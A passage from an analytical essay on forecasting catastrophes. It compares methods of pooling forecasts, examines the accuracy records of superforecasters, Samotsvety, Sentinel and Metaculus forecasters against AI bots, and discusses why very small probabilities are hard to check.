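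| Geometric mean of odds | O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), then O/(1 + O) | 0.48% |
| Extremised odds, exponent 1.5 | O^1.5/(1 + O^1.5) | 0.03% |

The arithmetic mean is the highest because the 2.0% forecast makes up more than half of the sum. The two geometric means are nearly equal for forecasts this small. They differ more for likelier events, where the geometric mean of odds is sounder because its probabilities for an event happening and not happening add up to 100%. If two people give an event 90% and 50%, the geometric mean of their probabilities is 67% for the event happening and 22% for it not happening, which add up to only 89%. Using odds gives 75% and 25%.

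Because Sentinel combines forecasts with a geometric mean, we can roughly estimate the size of its team. In the civil war forecast, the aggregate rose from 1.6% to 2% when one person went from 2.5% to 7%. If the others hardly changed their answers, there were about five forecasters. In a team of thirty, the same change by one person would barely have moved the aggregate.

Extremising moves a pooled forecast away from 50%, towards the nearer of 0% and 100%. In the last row of the table, it cuts the estimate to a fourteenth. An exponent of 1.2 would give 0.16%, and an exponent of 2 would give 0.002%.

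### Why anyone would extremise

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) uses two coins to show why averaging forecasts can give the wrong answer. One coin is fair and the other has heads on both sides. Somebody picks one at random and flips it, and it lands heads. Heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, so a forecaster who sees the flip should give odds of 2 to 1, or 67%, that the coin is two-headed. Suppose two forecasters both say 67%. If they watched the same flip, 67% is still the best answer. If they watched different flips of the same coin, it has landed heads twice, so the odds are 4 to 1 and the best answer is 80%, but averaging their forecasts still gives 67%.

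In the general version of the model, each forecaster sees part of a common pool of evidence. The less their parts overlap, the more the average understates what the group knows, and the further it should move from 50%. Satopää and colleagues expect the right amount of extremising to grow with the number, expertise and diversity of the forecasters, and to shrink when they collaborate or share sources.

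The new method was tested on forecasts of 123 events by 44 superforecasters from the second year of the IARPA tournament, with about 24 forecasts per event. Twenty-three of the events happened. For each event, the method estimated the forecasters' knowledge and overlap from the forecasts alone, without using the outcomes of other questions. The arithmetic mean had a Brier score of 0.132, the geometric mean of odds 0.128, and the new method 0.123. Giving every event a 19% chance, the share that happened, would have scored 0.152.

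The new method did slightly better on both calibration and discrimination. But its lead over the geometric mean was 0.005 per event, or about 0.6 in total across 123 events, and one fully confident forecast that proves wrong adds a penalty of 1, so one or two questions could have decided the ranking.

The explanation is also a reason to extremise the forecasts of catastrophe teams only lightly. Satopää and colleagues note that a superforecaster team's average often needs little or no extremising, because its members know a lot and have already shared it. Samotsvety fits that description well, since its members read one another's comments and often start from the same Metaculus forecast.

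### Extremising a rare event

Researchers developed extremising on ordinary questions because those questions get resolved. To tell whether an exponent of 1.2 works better than 1.5, they need many resolved questions, with a fair number resolving yes and a fair number resolving no. Karger told 80,000 Hours that most of the evidence on how to forecast comes from questions whose true answer is between 20% and 80%. In that range, 50% is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing. Satopää and colleagues built it into their model for simplicity and left other starting points to later work.

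It is a very poor starting point for a catastrophe. Suppose a second basket holds 999 fair coins and one two-headed coin. Somebody draws a coin, two forecasters each watch three different flips of it, and all six land heads. Each forecaster arrives at odds of 8 to 999, or 0.8%. Together they have seen six heads, so the odds should be 64 to 999, or 6%. Squaring the odds, which gave exactly the right answer for the two-coin basket, gives 0.006% here, about 900 times too low. It moves the forecast in the wrong direction because it treats both forecasters' evidence for the two-headed coin as evidence against it.

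The fix is to extremise away from the base rate instead of away from 50%. Suppose the five forecasters behind the 0.48% all started from a base rate of 0.2% and their separate evidence raised their estimates. An exponent of 1.5 should then raise the pooled forecast to 0.73%. If they started from 1% and their evidence lowered their estimates, the same exponent should lower the pooled forecast to 0.33%. The pooled forecast falls to 0.03% only if they started by thinking a catastrophe as likely as not. Forecasters of unprecedented events often disagree about the base rate itself, so even the direction of the adjustment can be in doubt.

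The choice of scale also affects the result, especially when probabilities are small. The formula in the table stretches the logarithm of the odds, while Satopää and colleagues use probits, a scale based on the bell curve. The two hardly differ on an ordinary question. Stretching a pooled forecast of 30% by 1.5 gives 21.9% with log odds and 21.6% with probits. For the five small forecasts, the results are 0.03% with log odds and 0.006% with probits. Results from a tournament full of ordinary questions therefore give no reason to prefer either scale.

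Nor would the Brier score have exposed a mistake. If 0.48% were exactly right, cutting it to 0.03% would worsen the expected score by about 0.00002, a tiny fraction of the differences in the superforecaster test. (In that test the researchers also replaced forecasts of 0% with 0.1%, to avoid infinite values, so the bottom of the scale was partly their own choice.)

The best evidence for lowering small probabilities comes from *Metaculus*' public crowd. *Is The Wisdom of Crowds Prone to Exaggeration?* finds that large groups on the site are often very accurate but give unlikely outcomes too high a probability and likely ones too low. That supports some correction, but a correction fitted at one probability can be far too strong at another. If events that a crowd puts at 10% happen 7% of the time, an exponent of about 1.18 corrects the forecast, lowering it by less than a third. The same exponent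 lowers the five forecasters' 0.48% to 0.19%, a cut of more than half.

An extremised probability for a rare catastrophe therefore deserves little trust unless the publisher states the base rate it started from and has tested the method on similarly rare events. Publishing the pooled odds without extremising them, as Sentinel appears to do, is the safer default.

### When one forecaster is much more worried

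The choice among ordinary averages matters most when one forecast is far from the rest. The table shows the effect of raising the highest of the five forecasts from 2% to 10%, or lowering the lowest from 0.1% to 0.0001%.

| Method | Original five | Highest becomes 10% | Lowest becomes 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.74% | 2.34% | 0.72% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.48% | 0.67% | 0.12% |

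Geometric pooling is often recommended as protection against outliers, but it protects only against high ones. A low outlier can pull the aggregate down almost without limit, and a single forecast of zero makes the aggregate zero. In the XPT, ten of the 161 people who estimated the chance of extinction through nuclear war by 2100 answered zero, including eight superforecasters. An analyst has to drop those answers or replace them with a small number, and the choice of number affects the result.

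*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean with an example in which one expert gives a claim a 1% probability and another gives it 10%. Someone who knows nothing about the subject and has no idea which expert to trust needs a single probability. If each expert is equally likely to be the one who is right, that probability is 5.5%, the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%.

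The gap can be far wider. Say five engineers inspect a bridge. Four put the chance of collapse this year at one in a million, and the fifth, who looked under the deck, says 10%. The arithmetic mean is 2% and the geometric mean of odds is 0.001%. If there is a one-in-five chance that the fifth engineer found a real crack, 0.001% is far too low.

One argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same answer whether people pool their forecasts before or after updating on news. Suppose two experts, at 1% and 10%, both learn something that is ten times as likely if the event is coming as if it is not. Each multiplies their odds by ten, and the geometric mean of odds gives 25% in either order. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities is 37% if they pool first, but 31% if they update first. That looks like a serious flaw in the arithmetic mean, but its defenders can reply that the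 news should also change how much one trusts each expert. The expert who said 10% was less surprised by the news, so their weight should rise from half to 64%, which makes the answer 37% in either order.

Geometric pooling also did a little better in the superforecaster test. But the forecasters there had read much the same news, and an unusual forecast was more likely to be a mistake than an insight. The result is weak evidence of how the method would perform on a panel where one member knows something the others don't.

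I would want to know what the worried engineer told the other forecasters. If they have seen the engineer's photographs and still say one in a million, discounting the 10% is reasonable. If nobody has asked why the engineer is worried, the 10% may be the most valuable forecast in the set, and a geometric mean gives it little weight.

Answers from real panels can be nearly as skewed as those of the bridge inspectors. In the XPT, 163 people estimated the chance of extinction through AI by 2100. Leaving out seven answers of zero and converting the rest to annual risks gives an arithmetic mean of 0.12%, a median of 0.013% and a geometric mean of 0.0055%. The arithmetic mean is 22 times the geometric mean, though both summarise the same answers.

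Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that experts' estimates of quantities include so many enormous errors that their average may never converge, however many experts join. This is a real risk for forecasts of deaths or dollars. Probabilities cannot exceed 100%, so their arithmetic mean does converge in a large enough panel, but a minority who give high probabilities can still account for most of it.

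## How accurate have these forecasters been on ordinary questions?

The best evidence that superforecasters make good forecasts comes from the second year of the IARPA tournament. The Good Judgment Project had picked its 60 superforecasters on their first-year results, so the second-year questions had played no part in their selection. Mellers and colleagues scored 85 questions in the first year and 114 in the second.

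### The tournament's second year

The table shows average Brier scores for the second year, grouped by how far into a question's open period people made their forecasts. The scores use the project's scale of 0 to 2, on which answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.50.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
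| Individuals, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained individuals were in its last. Someone who always gave 65% to the correct answer would score about 0.25, and someone who always gave it 81% would score 0.07. For a published forecast that nobody goes back to revise, the first-week score is the better guide. (People chose which questions to answer, and the table doesn't correct for that. When Mellers and colleagues compared scores within each question, superforecasters still led by a wide margin.)

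The superforecasters were better calibrated than the trained teams and better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, which explains much of their lead. The project's forecasters in general were slightly overconfident, especially when they were certain. Forecasts of 100% were right only about 70% of the time in the first fifth of a question's life and about 90% of the time in the last fifth. The calibration curves start at 50% because the researchers counted a forecast of 3%, for example, as 97% confidence that the event would not happen, so the curves show little about small probabilities specifically.

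A single result can reveal little about forecasting skill. One first-year question was whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their forecasts as weeks passed without incident. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which counted. Trained teams scored 1.44, equivalent to a constant forecast of 15%. That was worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained individuals, equivalent to 19%, though the trained teams may well have made the more sensible forecast.

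### The comparison with intelligence analysts

Superforecasters are best known for beating professional intelligence analysts. Karvetski (2021), in *Superforecasters*, a white paper from Good Judgment Inc, puts their lead at over 30%, even though the analysts could read classified information. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, quotes a different account from Tetlock, in which the project as a whole did 25% to 30% better than a prediction market inside the intelligence services.

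Oliver, a critic writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the winning forecasts combined thousands of ordinary forecasters with a few dozen superforecasters. A correction to *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* similarly replaces "superforecasters" with "the Good Judgment Project's best-performing aggregation method". That method gave some forecasters more weight, discounted old forecasts and pushed the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%. The comparison is impressive evidence for the whole system, but weaker evidence for five or six people who take the geometric mean of their forecasts.

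### Good Judgment Inc since 2015

Karvetski's paper also has newer data, from 108 questions that the company posted between 2015 and 2021 both to its superforecasters and on its public site, Good Judgment Open. The questions covered elections, economics, COVID-19 and other world events, and stayed open for 214 days on average, about twice as long as those in the tournament. In all, 219 superforecasters and 14,179 members of the public answered at least one.

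People who forecast later have an advantage because they have seen more news, so Karvetski compared only forecasts made on the same question on the same day. This gave 16,358 pairs of daily averages. Superforecasters averaged 0.166 and the public 0.259 on the scale of 0 to 2, where lower is better. Someone who always gave the right answer a 71% probability would score about the same as the superforecasters, and someone who gave it 64% would match the public. Combining each group's forecasts helped the public more, but superforecasters still did better, scoring 0.146 to the public's 0.195.

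| Measure | Superforecasters | Public site |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between forecast and frequency | 1.4 points | 6.8 points |
| Chance of ranking an event above a non-event | 95% | 87% |
| Typical spread among people on the same day | 4.6 points | 10.2 points |

The middle row shows how often a forecast for an outcome that happened was higher than a forecast for one that did not. Guessing would score 50%. The bottom row is the standard deviation of forecasts made on the same question on the same day. Karvetski treats the smaller spread as a sign of reliability, but colleagues who read one another's comments will also tend to agree.

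Karvetski concludes that users can take a superforecaster's probability at face value, which seems fair for ordinary questions. But an average error of 1.4 points, trivial for a forecast of 50%, is almost three times as large as a forecast of 0.5%.

Superforecasters also made their 59,756 forecasts on only 108 questions, or about 550 per question, so one unexpected election result would make hundreds of them wrong at once. The public was also easy to beat, since the average person on the site answered fewer than three of the questions, while the average superforecaster answered 25. And the company was assessing its own product. These limitations make the calibration figure of 1.4 points only a rough one, but they don't cast doubt on the superforecasters' lead, which is large and consistent with the tournament results.

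### Samotsvety's tournament wins

Samotsvety became known through its results on CSET-Foretell, a public forecasting site later renamed INFER. According to Samotsvety's *Team achievements*, a team of three, Nuño Sempere, Misha Yagudin and Eli Lifland, won the 2020 season with a relative Brier score of −0.912, against −0.062 for the runner-up. It won again in 2021 with −3.259, against −0.889 for the runner-up and −0.267 for a group of professional forecasters. In September 2022 it was leading for a third season, although its members had cut back.

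A relative Brier score compares a forecaster with other people who answered the same question. If the typical score on a question is 0.30 and a forecaster gets 0.20, the relative score is −0.10. A negative number means the forecaster did better than the crowd. The comparison allows for difficulty, since a hard question raises everybody's score.

The leaderboard totals must be sums of these differences over many questions, because Samotsvety's 2021 total was −3.259, and Brier scores run from 0 to 2, so an average difference can't be lower than −2. A team that beats the crowd by 0.10 on each of thirty questions gets −3, while a team that beats it by 0.20 on each of ten questions gets only −2, despite being more accurate on each. Without the number of questions, the totals show who won but not how accurate anyone was. Ratios between totals are even less informative, since Samotsvety's 2020 total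 was about fifteen times the runner-up's and the team was certainly not fifteen times as accurate.

The figures have also changed, perhaps because some of the season's questions resolved late. An earlier version of Samotsvety's *Team achievements* gives the 2021 result as −2.43, against −1.039 for the runner-up and +0.064 for the professionals, which would make the professionals slightly worse than the crowd. A discrepancy in the 2020 individual rankings is harder to explain. The team's summary lists its three members as fifth, sixth and seventh, but Lifland's entry lists him as first for that season.

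Members' scores on Good Judgment Open are easier to interpret. Twelve members list their average Brier score beside a median, and their scores are 18% to 37% lower than the median. Jonathan Mann, for example, has 0.156 against a median of 0.246. Karvetski found superforecasters 36% better than the public site's users, so the best of Samotsvety's members appear to be about as accurate as superforecasters. The comparison is rough because Samotsvety's members are compared with a median and the superforecasters with a mean.

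### Sentinel's calibration

Sentinel has had less time to build a record, but it publishes forecasts every week and most resolve quickly. In March 2026 a subscriber asked whether it had enough resolved forecasts to publish calibration figures. Sentinel said it did and pointed to a note Sempere had posted on Substack.

A team's accuracy figures are useful only if they come with the number of separate events and the spread of the forecasts between 0% and 100%. A team that forecasts the same war every week can collect fifty resolved forecasts that all depend on one decision. Hundreds of forecasts near 1% can also produce an excellent score with little skill.

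### Metaculus professionals against bots

Metaculus compares its Pro Forecasters with AI systems on the same questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten Pros beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, which amounts to a tie. The score is 100 times the difference between the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened. This lead means the Pros typically gave the right answer a probability about 0.3% higher than the bots did, for example 60.2% instead of 60%.

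The Pros used to beat the bots easily. In the four quarters from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, the bot team scored −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0 against them. Only the −8.9 could plausibly be due to chance, since *AI forecasting in 2026* gives it a 95% interval of −18.8 to 1. A score of −20.0 means the bots gave the right answer about 18% less probability than the Pros did. In spring 2026 the gap shrank to 1.25 points.

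Despite the tie, the bots could be about six points behind or six ahead, since Wilson's p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. Four of the ten individual Pros beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. The tie does not extend to bots in general, because a team of all 274 lost to the Pros by 12 points.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) compares AI systems with superforecasters on a separate benchmark, ForecastBench. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* cautions that FRI last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replies that the company has not seen AI match its superforecasters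 in work for clients, but acknowledges that the sample is small. It also cites the Pros' large lead on Metaculus, but the two rounds held in 2026 no longer support that argument.

The tie means that a client can now get similar accuracy on short-range questions from a good set of bots, not that the Pros have become less accurate since 2024. A head-to-head score also can't show whether either side is calibrated, because two teams that both gave probabilities that were too high on the same questions could also tie. These results therefore don't show whether the Pros share the Metaculus crowd's tendency to overestimate the chance of unlikely outcomes.

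### How much of a good record is luck?

The winner of a forecasting tournament is less likely to be one of the best forecasters than most people would guess. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) shows this with simulated contests. If there are 100 questions, each with a true probability of 50%, a perfect forecaster answers 50% every time and gets a total squared error of exactly 25. A worse forecaster who answers 40% or 60% at random gets 26 on average, but this total varies by luck with a standard deviation of 0.98, so the worse forecaster beats the perfect one about 15% of the time. In a contest with 100 of these worse forecasters, around 15 should finish ahead of the perfect one.

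Aldous then simulates 300 contestants and 100 questions with true probabilities from 5% to 95%. Each contestant's forecasts miss the true probability by a fixed amount, from 0 percentage points for the best contestant to 30 for the worst. The winner is most often around the hundredth most accurate, and the very best never win. The best contestants give nearly the same answers, so their scores are nearly the same, while the less accurate contestants' scores vary enough for a few to beat them.

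This extreme result depends on some contestants being almost perfect. When errors range from 15 to 45 points, better forecasters win more often, though many winners are still well below the top in skill. It is also much easier to rank two contestants than 300. Someone whose typical error is 10 points has a 78% chance of beating someone whose typical error is 15.

Aldous acknowledges that the model treats people's errors as independent. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so a mediocre forecaster is less likely to win by luck than the model suggests. The warning still applies to anyone chosen for a high finish in one contest. Samotsvety's members held fourth place on another site, Insight Prediction, "as a result of one (1) large bet" on the Russian invasion of Ukraine. To its credit, the team disclosed this, but a place earned by one bet is very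 weak evidence of skill.

The prize for finishing first can also distort the forecasts. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) points out that the Brier score gives people a reason to report their true beliefs, which is correct for someone who wants the best score on average. But Aldous notes that someone who cares only about winning does better by departing from those beliefs, because honest forecasts tend to get similar scores.

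### Does skill last?

An advantage that came from luck should shrink when the same people answer new questions. Mellers and colleagues found no sign of this among superforecasters in the second year, and *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) extends the finding to two consecutive years and hundreds of questions. Kokotajlo, drawing on Tetlock's book with Dan Gardner, reports that the advantage shrank a little. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and the correlation between all forecasters' results in successive years was 0.65.

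Those two figures don't fit together easily. If accuracy followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.65 would keep only about 27% of the top 2% in the top 2% a year later. Their average lead would shrink by about a third. Something must have held the superforecasters up, and the obvious candidate is that the project had moved them into teams with one another. Mellers and colleagues compare the effect to a "steroid injection". The project put all 60 into elite teams and left none behind in ordinary ones for comparison, so the second-year scores combine lasting individual skill with the benefit of good colleagues. (A looser rule for keeping the title could also explain part of the 70%.)

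That matters little to a client who hires a whole team that still works together, but more when a few superforecasters answer a survey alone.

A later IARPA tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, provides evidence about people outside elite teams. In 2018, researchers from SAGE, one of the competing groups, used the first 80 questions to predict who would do well on the other 108. Past results and activity, along with age, education and tests of intelligence, thinking style and knowledge, explained between 34% and 57% of the differences in accuracy between people. The highest figure came from a measure of past skill that allowed for how hard each question was and how early people had answered. The next year, with 547 paid recruits and 398 questions, the researchers explained 41% to 53% of the differences after 200 questions had resolved. In both years, after only 20 questions had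 resolved, past performance predicted accuracy better than the tests did.

Forecasting skill is real and fairly stable, and a few dozen resolved questions are enough to start identifying it. But even the best measure left about half of the differences between people unexplained. When the SAGE researchers gave better forecasters more weight, the combined forecasts improved, but more elaborate ways of ranking people added little, so knowing that someone is a good forecaster is much more useful than knowing their exact rank.

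Samotsvety's repeated wins are hard to attribute to luck for the same reason. If ten equally good teams had entered each season, the winner of the first would have had a one in ten chance of also winning the second. But the record belongs mainly to three people, Sempere, Yagudin and Lifland. Seven forecasters contributed to the nuclear risk forecast that Samotsvety (2022) published in October, and only Sempere and Yagudin had been on the winning team. Lifland sent comments. Vidur Kapur and Tolga Bilge, who along with Sempere connect Samotsvety to Sentinel, were not on the winning team either, although both are superforecasters with good records.

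Those personal records may make the group look more accurate than it is. Samotsvety's members list their prizes and high finishes, and someone who entered five contests has an incentive to mention only the two that went well. The group may also have invited many of them to join because of those results. A better test would fix the membership and the questions in advance, then score every forecast that followed.

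### Months, not decades

Nearly all of this evidence concerns questions that resolved within about a year. The IARPA questions lasted a few months on average, and the questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 contest, which ran from January to mid-April, all resolved by May. Within a year, superforecasters' accuracy declines slowly as they forecast further ahead. Karvetski found that even 300 days before a question resolved, their average error was lower than that of the public site's users 30 days before.

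Extending that line very far would be a mistake. Kokotajlo cites Tetlock's earlier research on political experts, whose accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. Tetlock and Gardner also found no evidence, in their book, that anyone can predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious. Superforecasters might do better than the political experts, but Samotsvety's October 2024 table covers ten years, so nobody can score it in full until 2034.

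## Can a forecast of one percent be checked?

When somebody scores Samotsvety's ten-year table in 2034, most of its sixteen kinds of catastrophe probably won't have happened. If no asteroid has killed a million people in a year, the group's forecast of 0.02% will look right, but a forecast of 2% would look nearly as good. One such result can't distinguish the two forecasts, but several hundred can if the events are independent and every outcome is recorded.

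### How long a quiet run has to be

Suppose a team gives a 2% chance to each of a series of independent events. If 2% is correct, the chance that none of the first n events happens is 0.98 to the power n. That is 82% for ten events and 36% for fifty. It first drops below 5%, the usual threshold for doubting a hypothesis, at 149 events. The table gives the number of events needed for other probabilities, and how long a team would take to reach that number if it learned the outcomes of ten events a year.

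| True chance of each event | Questions without an event before such a run has less than a 5% chance | Time at ten questions a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 3 years |
| 2% | 149 | 15 years |
| 1% | 299 | 30 years |
| 0.5% | 598 | 60 years |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 300 years |

The number of questions needed to check a forecast is about three divided by the forecast probability. This is the "rule of three", which some XPT forecasters applied to the years since 1945.

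Assuming ten independent questions a year may be optimistic. A team might ask in one month whether Russia will use a nuclear weapon, whether it will attack a NATO country and whether NATO troops will fight in Ukraine, and one decision in Moscow could settle all three. If 149 questions each had a 2% chance of resolving yes, but they fell into fifteen groups and all the questions in a group resolved the same way, the chance that none resolved yes would be 74% instead of 5%.

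An event is much stronger evidence than a non-event. Say Freya gives every question 0.1% and Gustav gives every question 2%. If an event happens, Gustav gave it twenty times the probability that Freya did, so the evidence favours his number by 20 to 1. If it doesn't happen, Freya gave that outcome 99.9% and Gustav gave it 98%, so the evidence shifts towards her number by a factor of only 1.019. It takes 157 non-events to favour Freya's number by 20 to 1. If a hundred non-events come before a single event, the evidence still favours Gustav's number by about 3 to 1.

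No country has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since Nagasaki. If the risk was the same every year, that record is a little less than five times as likely with an annual risk of 0.1% as with one of 2%. Someone who first thought 2% five times as likely as 0.1% would now consider them about equally likely.

### Scoring very small probabilities

Suppose Gustav is right, and every event has a 2% chance. Freya's forecasts of 0.1% are then too low by a factor of 20, but her Brier score will be worse than his by an average of only (0.02 − 0.001)², or 0.00036. A forecaster who gives 50% to an event with a true chance of 51.9% incurs the same average penalty, and most people would call that forecast excellent.

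The log score distinguishes between these two mistakes. Freya's average score, with the sign reversed, is 0.139, and Gustav's is 0.098. The difference of 0.041 is 57 times what the other forecaster loses by saying 50%.

The log score also picks out the better forecaster more often than the Brier score does. Although Gustav is right, Freya gets the better Brier score over 100 questions if no more than one event happens, which has a 40% chance. She gets the better log score only if no event happens, which has a 13% chance. The log score can't avoid that error, because 100 questions without an event are evidence for the lower forecast.

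Most forecasters' average scores combine rare events with ordinary ones, which hides skill on the rare events even more. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 50 questions that are close to coin tosses and 50 about events with a 5% chance. One forecaster gets every rare event exactly right but says 50% on all the others, for an average Brier score of 0.125. A second knows only that 5% of the rare events happen, but scores 0.15 on the near coin tosses, where the first scores 0.25. The second forecaster's average is about 0.1, which is better because lower Brier scores are better, even though that forecaster would be useless for warning anyone about a disaster.

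The two forecasters nearly tie on the log score. If the second gets a Brier score of 0.15 on the coin tosses with calibrated forecasts of 82% and 18%, the overall log scores are 0.35 for the first and 0.34 for the second.

Calibration can mislead too. Paleka and colleagues describe a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. This forecaster looks worse calibrated, because 20% of the favourites win instead of 10%, and none of the others wins. Yet the informed forecaster has the smaller total squared error over the hundred questions, 0.85 compared with 0.99.

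Errors in recording outcomes matter much more for tiny probabilities than for ordinary ones. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% when an automated search system decides how questions resolved. At an error rate of 1%, events with a true chance of 0.1% will appear to happen 1.1% of the time. A forecaster who correctly gave them a 0.1% chance would seem to have guessed too low by a factor of eleven, so someone has to check by hand each unlikely event that the system records as having happened.

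### Ten years without the event

Each year without a catastrophe gives only a little evidence that the risk is low. Suppose the five forecasts from earlier examples (0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 0.8% and 2.0%) are rival estimates of a constant annual risk. A reader who thinks them equally likely to be right starts with an average estimate of 0.74%.

After ten years without the event, the reader multiplies the weight on each estimate by the probability of ten such years under that estimate, then rescales the weights to total 100%. The probability is 99% under the lowest estimate and 82% under the highest. The weight on the highest estimate falls from 20% to 17.6%, and the average falls from 0.74% to 0.70%. A century without the event would lower the average to 0.44%, and halving the original 0.74% would take nearly 150 years. A single event in the first year would raise it to 1.35%.

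A team that cuts its estimate sharply after a calm decade must therefore have some reason besides the calm, such as a new treaty or a better vaccine. (For human extinction, a quiet record is the only kind anyone will ever see, since nobody would be left to score a forecast of it that came true.)

### How often do "impossible" events happen?

To check calibration, researchers group forecasts of similar probability and count how many of the events in each group happened. The IARPA tournament is the best source of data on superforecasters, but its organisers deliberately avoided rare events. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that IARPA considered questions about events with a chance below 10% or above 90% too easy, and aimed for questions between those limits.

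Participants gave extreme answers anyway. Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions over three years, mostly by people who were not superforecasters. Forecasters claimed to be certain in 7.8% of the forecasts but were right in only 84% of those, so an outcome they had given no chance happened about one time in six. Forecasts of 95% were better calibrated and were right 90% of the time.

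Forecasters on Good Judgment Open showed the same overconfidence near zero. Karvetski found that forecasts in their lowest bin averaged 0.4%, but the outcomes happened 6.5% of the time, about sixteen times as often as forecast. Superforecasters answering the same 108 questions were not overconfident in this way. But Karvetski's text gives no separate figure for their lowest bin, and their average calibration error of 1.4 points covers the whole scale.

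Even a perfect result in that bin would prove little about catastrophe forecasts. Suppose the superforecasters had given 0.4% to each of a hundred independent outcomes and none had happened. The chance of that is 67% if the true probability of each was 0.4%, but still 37% if it was 1%. The result on the public site is more informative, because at a rate of 6.5%, six or seven of a hundred outcomes would happen, when the forecasts implied less than one.

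Metaculus has published calibration results since its early days. *Analysis of 20,000 predictions* (2016) reports that the site's better predictors were well calibrated, especially at low probabilities. But the calibration chart covers only 48 questions, so it is weaker evidence than the number of predictions suggests. If all 48 had been about events with a 3% chance, there would still have been a 23% chance that none happened.

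A later analysis found that the Metaculus crowd gives unlikely outcomes too high a probability, the opposite of what Karvetski found on Good Judgment Open. The two findings can both be right, because Karvetski's calibration curves describe individuals' forecasts, some of them wildly overconfident, while pooling a crowd's forecasts evens out the extremes. A team's published aggregate could err in either direction, depending on how confident its members are and how it combines their forecasts.

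The record on AI is thinner. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* examines 64 yes-or-no questions and concludes that they are too few to establish whether the community's forecasts are well calibrated. The forecasts on those questions covered the whole range of probabilities, so the number that could test a forecast of 1% must be even smaller.

Limits on which forecasts people can enter, or which ones analysts will score, can also distort the lowest bin. If a site accepts nothing below 1%, someone who believes 0.1% has to enter a number ten times as high, and the site's users will seem to exaggerate small risks. The lowest bin that Metaculus described in 2016 ran from 1% to 5%, so its chart could not test smaller forecasts. Metaculus' *FAQ* now gives 99.9% as an example of a forecast that some events allow, which is equivalent to a 0.1% chance that the event won't happen. A fair test of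 forecasts below 1% would have to use forecasts entered without a 1% minimum.

### Do fine distinctions between small numbers mean anything?

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether small differences between forecasts, such as 2% versus 6%, carry information by removing them and checking whether accuracy suffered. The study used 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions from the Good Judgment Project. It divided the probability scale into seven equal bins and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, so every forecast from 0% to 14% became about 7%.

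The table shows how much rounding changed the scores of forecasts in that lowest bin. A plus sign means the scores got worse.

| Forecasters | Brier score, average question | Brier score, median question | Log score, median question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | +86% | +32% | +55% |
| All forecasters | +3% | −0.5% | −7.5% |

The distinctions superforecasters drew between probabilities below 14% were therefore informative. For forecasters in general, rounding slightly improved scores on the median question, presumably because it moved people away from rash forecasts of 0%.

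The percentages in the table make small differences in score look large. If a superforecaster gives an event 2% and it doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 7% raises the score to about 0.005, which is about twelve times as high but still tiny. A stronger objection is that 7% may have been too high for most of the events in the bin, in which case rounding to 2% might have done little harm. Friedman and colleagues partly answer this by also rounding to the average of the forecasts in each bin, and they report that their overall findings held.

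The data from Friedman and colleagues can't be used to check forecasts much below 1%. Three-quarters of the forecasts were multiples of five percentage points. About 19% were 0% or 100%, and the researchers changed these to 1% and 99% for the log score to avoid infinite penalties. Many of the others were easy because the question was about to close, when a low number often just reflects how little time is left. The researchers counted 109,240 forecasts of at most 5% or at least 95% made within two weeks of closing. They also found benefits from precision at longer horizons, but the average forecast in their data came only 76 days before the deadline.

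They also estimated how many equal bins each person could divide the probability scale into before finer divisions stopped helping. The average superforecaster managed 11.3 bins, each about nine percentage points wide. That figure is probably conservative, because most people answered too few questions to show that they could use narrower bins. Equal bins also can't show whether someone is more precise near zero than around 50%. Still, the study supports trusting a superforecaster's choice between 1% and 10% far more than a choice between 0.1% and 0.5%.

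### Kwong's argument about nuclear forecasts

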